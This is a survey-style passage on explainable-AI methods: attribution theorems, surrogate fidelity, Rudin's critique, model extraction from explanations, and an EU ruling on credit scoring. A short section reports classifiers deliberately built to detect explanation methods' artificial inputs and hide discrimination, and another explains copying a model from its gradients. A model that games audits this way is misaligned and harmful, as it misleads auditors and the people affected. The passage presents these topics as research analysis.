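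This figure is too optimistic as a guarantee. A query detects the response if it falls in a small cube around the point where the output changes most. The proof counts the whole cube, but if that point is in a corner of the permitted range, only 1/1,024 of the cube lies inside the range, so the worst case needs about 22 million queries. Even without this correction, the paper's formula gives around 200 million queries for twenty features. Querying is practical for one feature at a time but quickly becomes impractical for many at once. The computation SIVIA needs grows in the same way.

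### Different neighbourhoods

Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at a particular question. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show why no single attribution method suits every question. They prove that eight methods each find the linear function that best approximates the model over some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and in whether the linear function has to match the model's outputs or its slopes.

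| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Extremely close to the present input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The present input plus random noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | On the line from zero to the present input | Slopes |
| LIME and Kernel SHAP | The present input with some features set to zero | Outputs |

An explanation can therefore be accurate in its own neighbourhood and wrong in another, which Han and colleagues call a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any linear function could achieve there. For the small network, that minimum is 4 logits. The linear function given by the gradient at (0.25, 0.5) is exact for every positive x1, but it is wrong by 16 logits at x1 = −1.

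The theorem is easy to prove, because every linear function is at least that far from the model somewhere, and one can always choose a neighbourhood there. It is mainly useful for explaining the disagreements that Krishna and colleagues measured. Bilodeau and colleagues' negative result is stronger, because the failures it describes occur right around the input the user asked about.

Han and colleagues propose choosing an attribution method by checking whether it recovers the model when the model is linear. Gradients and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, whereas LIME with features switched on and off, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous data. The products are also correct, but they measure the amount each feature contributes rather than the rate at which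 the output changes with it, and only the rates pass the check because it defines success as recovering the weights.

In their experiments, the best method also depended on how the features were changed. They explained a neural network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features, then changed the features that each method ranked lowest. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients were best at identifying unimportant features. When they added random noise instead, gradients and SmoothGrad were best. A removal test therefore partly measures whether the method and the test use the same neighbourhood.

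### When an explanation rules anything out

Bilodeau and colleagues fix a question in advance, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about how the model treats other inputs. They start from all the models a user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one input excludes the models that predict something else for that input, and learning the explanation may exclude more. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it narrows the sets of predictions that the remaining models could make.

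An attribution can exclude a few models without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant except at its cuts, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes trees with a cut exactly through the input. But moving that cut very slightly gives a tree that has a zero gradient there and makes the same predictions on the sample, so the user learns nothing about those predictions.

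The results depend on both the explanation and the set of possible models.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP with independent features | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchors that allow exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
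| Perfect anchors | | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The proof for gradients changes a function only inside a tiny ball around the input, so the function can have the required slope there and behave in any way outside. The proof for SHAP is harder because SHAP uses outputs from much of the input space, but it depends only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore make any predictions on the sample and adjust its output elsewhere to restore the average.

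SHAP remains uninformative even for models that add up one tree per feature, where it seems most successful because each SHAP value is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, a feature's contribution at one value does not restrict its contribution at any other value.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. When two features are always equal in the data, SHAP with independent filling still uses the model's outputs for inputs where they differ. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP can then be uninformative even for functions that are constant on the squares of a known grid, because changing the outputs for these impossible inputs changes the attributions without changing any real prediction.

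The negative results still hold given any finite number of explanations, although the proof for anchors requires boxes that do not overlap. These theorems about SHAP and anchors concern trees, but the constructions should carry over to ReLU networks of unlimited size, which can also change their output within arbitrarily narrow regions of the input.

A simple remedy for gradients is to report how stable they are. In the small network, the slope for x1 is −8 at every value from just above 0 to 1. Someone who knows this, and that the logit is 3 at x1 = 0.25, can work out the logit for every x1 in that range. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative even for the set of all functions with bounded, continuous slopes if it is reported with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius.

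### Lines, slices and regions with volume

A perfect anchor is a box containing the current input in which the model gives the same class with probability 1. It is informative because new cases have a positive probability of falling in the box, and the user then knows their class. A box with 99.9% precision is uninformative for deep trees, because the exceptions could lie at any of the sampled points.

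Günther and colleagues do not discuss Adam and Likas's ranges or the regions found by interpolation, but their definition has consequences for both. A proven box with some width in every feature is a perfect anchor, so it should be informative. An interpolated region should be informative for the same reason if it has volume where data can occur. An abductive explanation that fixes a continuous feature at an exact value covers such a thin slice of the input space that a random case has zero probability of falling there. Widening the exact values into intervals can therefore make the explanation informative as well as easier to read.

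By the same reasoning, a one-feature range covers only a line of inputs. In the small network, x1 can move between −0.4517 and 0.4517 when x2 is exactly 0.5. If we knew only that the network was continuous, this range would not restrict its output at x2 = 0.501.

A known limit on slopes extends the guarantee from the line to a box containing it. If the logit is at least 1.386 along the line and changes by at most 2 per unit of x2, it cannot fall below 0 until x2 has moved by 0.693. The class is therefore guaranteed for every x1 in the range and every x2 from −0.193 to 1.

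An explanation that is uninformative in this sense can still be useful. Günther and colleagues measure what an explanation reveals about random new cases. But someone who plans to change only one feature will stay exactly on the line, and for that person the range is a correct and complete answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' question about direction also concerns only this line. The same range would therefore rate differently under the two definitions, and which one to use depends on whether the user wants to understand other cases or change this one.

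### Ranking correlated features

Another theorem concerns retraining a model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider three desirable properties for a ranking of features by overall importance. A ranking is faithful if it matches the model's own attributions, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it orders every pair of features. "Complete" here does not refer to attributions adding up.

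No feature ranking can be complete, stable across trained models and faithful to each model if some pair of features comes out in opposite orders in different models. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model, so it contradicts the models with the opposite order. The proof is short and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

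If x1 and x2 were almost equal in the data, a network that used only x1 would predict about as well as one that used only x2, and training could produce either one by chance. When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their ranking about half the time. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

They also predict how unequal the attributions become in gradient-boosted trees, which are built one after another, each correcting the errors of those before. A feature used early gets a lasting advantage. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that the one used early will get 5.3 times the importance of the other. In measurements, the trees used it 2.0 times as often as the other when they had one split, and 1.3 times as often when they had a depth of three, so the formula is only a rough guide.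 The theorem applies to neural networks provided that training tends to make one feature in each correlated group dominant, and different features in different runs.

Their solution is to average the attributions of at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features cannot be separated. The average describes what models of that kind tend to learn, but a rejected loan applicant needs only a ranking that is faithful to the lender's actual model, even if retraining would have changed it. Caraker and colleagues say Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is incorrect, since SHAP has both.

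### Worst cases and trained networks

An obvious objection to the negative results is that they allow for strange models that training would never produce. This objection is stronger against Günther and colleagues, whose proofs use functions that change abruptly within arbitrarily small distances. They also count an explanation as uninformative unless it excludes some predictions with certainty. But a user might reasonably believe that the output of most trained networks with a slope of −8 keeps falling for some distance, and so learn something from the slope. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work.

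The reply is weaker against Bilodeau and colleagues. The altered small network has only one more neuron than the original and is no steeper, yet it reverses the effect of x1 without changing any SHAP value. Their experiments also used ordinary trained networks. The results on direction would be more convincing if the experiments had corrected for whether each feature was above or below average.

There is some indirect evidence that training can produce models for which explanations work. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which networks trained to resist small, deliberate changes to images had gradients that people found easier to interpret. This fits their theorem, since the outputs of such networks should change less abruptly. But a gradient that looks sensible may still be a poor guide to the output for inputs some distance away.

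The person who receives the explanation has to know that the model is simple enough. An organisation that holds the weights could calculate a limit on the model's slopes and report it with each attribution. Without such a limit, an attribution can still suggest what to check. For example, when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on the word "Posting", a developer could test this by deleting the word from some messages and running the classifier again.

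## 1995 to 2026: Explaining a model versus reproducing it

An attribution is hard to check because it makes no predictions. A surrogate imitates the network's predictions, so an analyst can run both on the same inputs and measure how closely they agree. For three decades, researchers have used this agreement, called fidelity, as evidence that a surrogate explains the network. But a surrogate can reproduce a network's outputs without depending on the same features. Conversely, a few accurate explanations can be enough to copy a network that its owner wants to keep secret.

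### Fidelity in rule extraction

In the 1990s, researchers tried to turn trained networks into rules or decision trees that people could read. Thrun's rules for the robot arm came with a proof, but most extracted rules only approximated the network, so researchers needed ways to judge the approximation. Dembinsky and colleagues trace several of today's criteria to a 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues. Fidelity is how fully the rules capture what the network has learned, and accuracy is how well they predict the true labels. Consistency means that repeating the extraction gives equivalent rules.

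Craven and Shavlik published a well-known extraction algorithm at about the same time. It runs the trained network on many inputs, including artificial ones, and grows a decision tree from the network's classifications. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs that it classifies the same way the network does.

The small network assigns an input to the class when |x1| is at most 0.5 + x2/4. A tree that cuts x1 at −0.5 and 0.5 and accepts everything in between agrees with the network on 87.5% of all possible inputs, without using x2. Cutting x2 at zero as well, with separate limits for x1 in each half, raises the agreement to 93.75%. Each time the number of x2 bands doubles again, the disagreement halves. No finite tree of this kind matches the network exactly, because the tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes and the network's are slanted.

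Dembinsky and colleagues report that many authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. They define fidelity as how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning. Agreement between outputs cannot establish this, yet it is what researchers usually measure. For surrogates, their review lists 34 sources that propose measures of "output faithfulness" and only three for "internal faithfulness". They also warn of circularity. If an algorithm builds a surrogate by maximising fidelity, a high fidelity score mainly shows that the algorithm worked.

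### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of this kind "must be wrong". An explanation that reproduced everything the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, 10% of the explanations are incorrect, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

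The small network's tangent at (0.25, 0.5), 4 − 8·x1 + 2·x2, is a surrogate of this kind because it matches the logit only where x1 is 0 or more. It gives the right class for 75% of all inputs, but a test limited to points near (0.25, 0.5) would show perfect fidelity.

Rudin's conclusion holds for any surrogate that is simpler than the function it imitates, but such a surrogate can still be exactly right in a known region, as the tangent is when x1 is at least 0. Anyone who can query the model can also check whether the surrogate's output matches the model's in a given case. The argument does not apply to explanations that are not meant to reproduce the model, such as the range of x1 over which a decision stays the same.

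Rudin considers a second problem more important. A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using completely different features, and a query does not solve this. Suppose that x2 always equals 1 − 2|x1| in the data, as it does at (0.25, 0.5). The surrogate 6·x2 then has perfect fidelity on those data, because it gives exactly the small network's logit in every case, even though it does not use x1. But if x1 fell from 0.25 to 0 while x2 stayed at 0.5, the network's logit would rise from 3 to 5 and the surrogate's would stay at 3.

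Rudin's own example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that courts in the United States use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, rather than race itself. A surrogate could then predict its scores correctly from race and still misdescribe how it computes them, so ProPublica's surrogate could not establish which features COMPAS uses. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a model that never uses race can treat racial groups very differently.

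### Explanations as answers to a stated question

Bordt and colleagues view an explanation as a statistic of a function, which offers a reply to the first part of Rudin's argument. A mean does not reproduce a data set, but it can still be the right answer to a particular question about the data. Similarly, a slope of −8 is correct for small changes to x1 at 0.25 and incorrect for small changes at −0.25.

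Rudin's position is closer to this than the title of her paper suggests. She proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and objects mainly to calling them explanations. How safely people can use them remains in dispute. Bordt and colleagues are not very optimistic either. They compare attributions with the p-value, a statistic that has an exact definition but that scientists often mistake for the probability that a hypothesis is true. They expect most explanations to be useful mainly to people with training, which is little help to a defendant or a loan applicant. Counterfactuals are their main exception.

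Interpreting a statistic requires connecting its formula to an everyday idea such as importance. Bordt and colleagues describe two ways to argue for such a connection. The first is to show that several independent definitions are equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s. Attribution methods don't meet this standard because their results differ. The second is to list the properties any good definition should have and prove that only one formula has them. Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem for Shapley values has this form, although it leaves open how to fill in missing features.

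A related defence compares explanations with scientific idealisations, such as a calculation that ignores air resistance. The calculation is inexact but useful because physicists know when air resistance is small enough to ignore. This defence applies to a surrogate only if someone has established where its error is small.

Rudin recommends using a model that people can read. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features, though she acknowledges the large gains from deep learning on images.

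There is a strong case for preferring a readable model when it is accurate enough, but reading it does not answer every question. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a model that adds up one curve per feature. A doctor can read from the curves how a prediction would change if a patient's data changed, but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use, because that also depends on who the patients are. A fairness measure shows this directly.

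### Several simple models in place of one

If one simple surrogate fails in part of the input space, an analyst can use several. Two are enough for the small network: 4 − 8·x1 + 2·x2 for positive x1 and 4 + 8·x1 + 2·x2 for negative x1. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) presents a way to select a small set from many local explanations, each of which can make predictions. It adds one explanation at a time, choosing the one that most increases the share of cases imitated within a permitted error, most reduces the average error, or does best on a combination of the two.

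On many of the twelve data sets tested, five local models imitated the original about as well as 500 did. This makes Rudin's first objection less serious in practice. Five linear models are also wrong for some inputs, but a person can read them, and together they may be wrong much less often than one.

The set also needs a rule for choosing which local model to apply to a new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues use the model assigned to the most similar case in the training data, which can be the wrong one near a fold such as x1 = 0 in the small network. On census data about adults' incomes, the full set of local models imitated the neural network worse on new cases than one linear model for everybody did, although that single model came within the permitted error for only about 60% of cases.

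Seppäläinen and colleagues also observe that several local models often fit the same case almost equally well. They use this redundancy to shorten the list. But it is a problem for faithfulness, because measuring fidelity cannot show which of these models depends on the features in the same way as the original model does.

### Copying the network's mistakes

A surrogate with high fidelity may also fail to capture what makes the network accurate. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this with networks that predict a number instead of a class. Each experiment compared the network with two linear models, a baseline trained on the data and a surrogate trained to copy the network's outputs. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the small network, the best linear surrogate over the whole input range is 2·x2, and its R²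 is 0.2 because it misses all the variation due to x1.

On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R² on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear baseline | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced nearly all the variation in the network's outputs but predicted costs less accurately than a linear model fitted without the network. This is partly unavoidable, because a linear model fitted by least squares has the smallest squared error of any linear model on its training data, so a linear surrogate can at best equal it there. The surrogate does worse because it also copies the network's errors.

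In a second experiment, on California house prices, Eshbaugh trained the network only on areas in the middle 80% by income, then tested it on the poorest and richest tenths as well. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle group and the richest tenth. The surrogate's typical error was higher than the network's in the middle group (0.72 against 0.52) but lower in the richest tenth (0.84 against 0.93). Fidelity did not reflect this reversal because it does not depend on the true prices.

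An accurate account of a network should include its mistakes, so these results are evidence only against using the surrogates to learn about medical costs or house prices. They don't show whether the surrogates depended on the same features as the networks.

### Models that agree on the answer

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for language models. Researchers often study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and hope that their findings also apply to closed ones. Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each about a short passage.

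For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured "yes" over "no", on the logit scale. They then removed one sentence at a time and took the resulting change as that sentence's attribution. Finally, they calculated the squared correlation between each pair of models, once for the predictions and once for the attributions. A value of 1 means that one model's results are an exact linear function of the other's.

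The median was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered the median for attributions to 0.17. Random variation between runs cannot explain the 0.45, because repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better.

Most of the gap comes from combining questions with different correct answers, so it is weak evidence that the models agree on the answers but not on the reasons. Two models that are usually right will both favour "yes" on one group of questions and "no" on the other, and this alone produces a high correlation between their answers. Attributions compare a model with itself on the same question, so the effect cancels out. The next table gives the medians after separating the questions by correct answer.

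| Questions | Agreement on predictions | Agreement on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is yes, both models right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Correct answer is no, both models right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

The gap largely closes when the correct answer is the same. It reverses when both models are right, though selecting those questions also narrows the range of predictions, which tends to lower their correlation. The experiment therefore does not show that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Close agreement on answers is still weak evidence of agreement on reasons, because a value of 0.45 leaves more than half the variation in one model's attributions unexplained.

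Similar internal activity was no better evidence. The open models distributed their attention over the text very similarly (median agreement 0.90), but one model's attention patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences affected another model's answer (median 0.002).

An open model can still be a useful stand-in for a closed one on some questions. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to find the sentence that mattered most to the closed GPT-4o. On the one-third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a simple rule based on shared words. On the remaining questions, it succeeded only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in an answer did not help predict when it would succeed.

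Nobody had trained these models to imitate one another, so the figures may not carry over to surrogates fitted to a particular network. The study also omits the GPT-5 and Claude families, because their interfaces do not provide the probabilities the method needs. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on attributions whenever someone uses one model to explain another, and the wide variation in their results supports this.

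### Classifiers built to mislead

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can deliberately build a classifier that discriminates in its real decisions but gets explanations from LIME and SHAP that hide this. Both methods run the classifier on artificial inputs, which can look different from real cases. If the classifier behaves differently on them, an explanation may describe that behaviour correctly but misrepresent the decisions that affect people.

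Bordt and colleagues cite this work when they warn against treating a zero attribution for a protected feature, such as race, as proof that a classifier is fair. An auditor does better to compare the decisions that different groups receive in real cases. This comparison measures the suspected harm directly and does not depend on how an explanation method creates its inputs.

### Explanations that give away the model

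An explanation can also reveal more than its provider intended. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one gradient and one output are enough to reproduce the model. The small network takes two of each. At (0.25, 0.5), the logit is 3 and the slopes are −8 and 2, which gives the formula 4 − 8·x1 + 2·x2. At (−0.25, 0.5), the logit is again 3 but the slopes are 8 and 2, which gives 4 + 8·x1 + 2·x2. The two formulas agree only at x1 = 0, so someone who knows that the network has a single fold can place it there and write down the whole function.

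*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this idea to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. As the input moves along a line, the gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off. The algorithm finds these points by repeatedly halving a section of the line. The change in the gradient at each point gives one neuron's weights, except for their sign, and solving a set of linear equations then determines the signs. The recovered network has the same outputs as the original, though its weights may differ.

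For h hidden neurons, the number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h and does not depend on the number of features, d. With outputs alone, it must grow at least in proportion to d·h. For a network with 784 features and 100 hidden neurons, the size of Adam and Likas's digit network, these expressions are about 460 and 78,400, ignoring constant factors. The theorem requires the neurons' weights to be linearly independent, so it does not cover networks with more hidden neurons than features, or the small network, whose two neurons have opposite weights.

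For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a new network to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On handwritten digits, a copy of a convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network of the same type needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000. The reduction was only about tenfold for two deeper networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and almost disappeared when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11. Releasing SmoothGrad's smoothed gradients instead of raw ones gave practically no protection against copying.

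These experiments measure how often the copy classifies images correctly, not how often it agrees with the original. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, note that an accurate copy can disagree with its original because the two generalise differently. The query counts may therefore understate how many queries an exact reproduction requires.

Oksuz and colleagues review 25 studies that use explanations to attack a model or its data, 13 of which are about copying the model. They conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe and that the risk depends on what information the explanation releases. Gradients can reveal weights, and a counterfactual reveals a point near the decision boundary, whereas LIME and SHAP values for single pixels helped little in copying an image classifier. Some of the other studies reconstruct people's private data from explanations, so a report about one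 customer may itself need protection.

### What a company has to tell

An Austrian customer was refused a phone contract because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right and addressed its conflict with trade secrets.

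datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which entitles a person to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" appears to require faithfulness, not just fidelity. A surrogate such as 6·x2 would predict every real applicant's score correctly but would not describe the procedure that produced it.

The Court did not accept a complex formula as an explanation, even though giving the customer the algorithm would meet any demand for fidelity by letting them reproduce every score.

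The Court suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to giving them a counterfactual or a one-feature range. A lender that used the small network with a threshold of 0.8 could tell a refused applicant at (0.6, 0.5) that a low enough x1 would have led to approval, but that no change to x2 alone would have. Both statements are exactly true of the model and require no surrogate.

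Knowing which feature was decisive may not always be enough. According to the Court of Justice, an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. If the applicant knew that x1 was decisive, she could check whether the lender had recorded it correctly, but she still wouldn't know whether the lender had good reason to give it so much weight.

Such an answer also reveals little about the model, because it identifies only one point on the decision boundary. A service that answered unlimited questions of this kind would reveal much more. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's right to an explanation.
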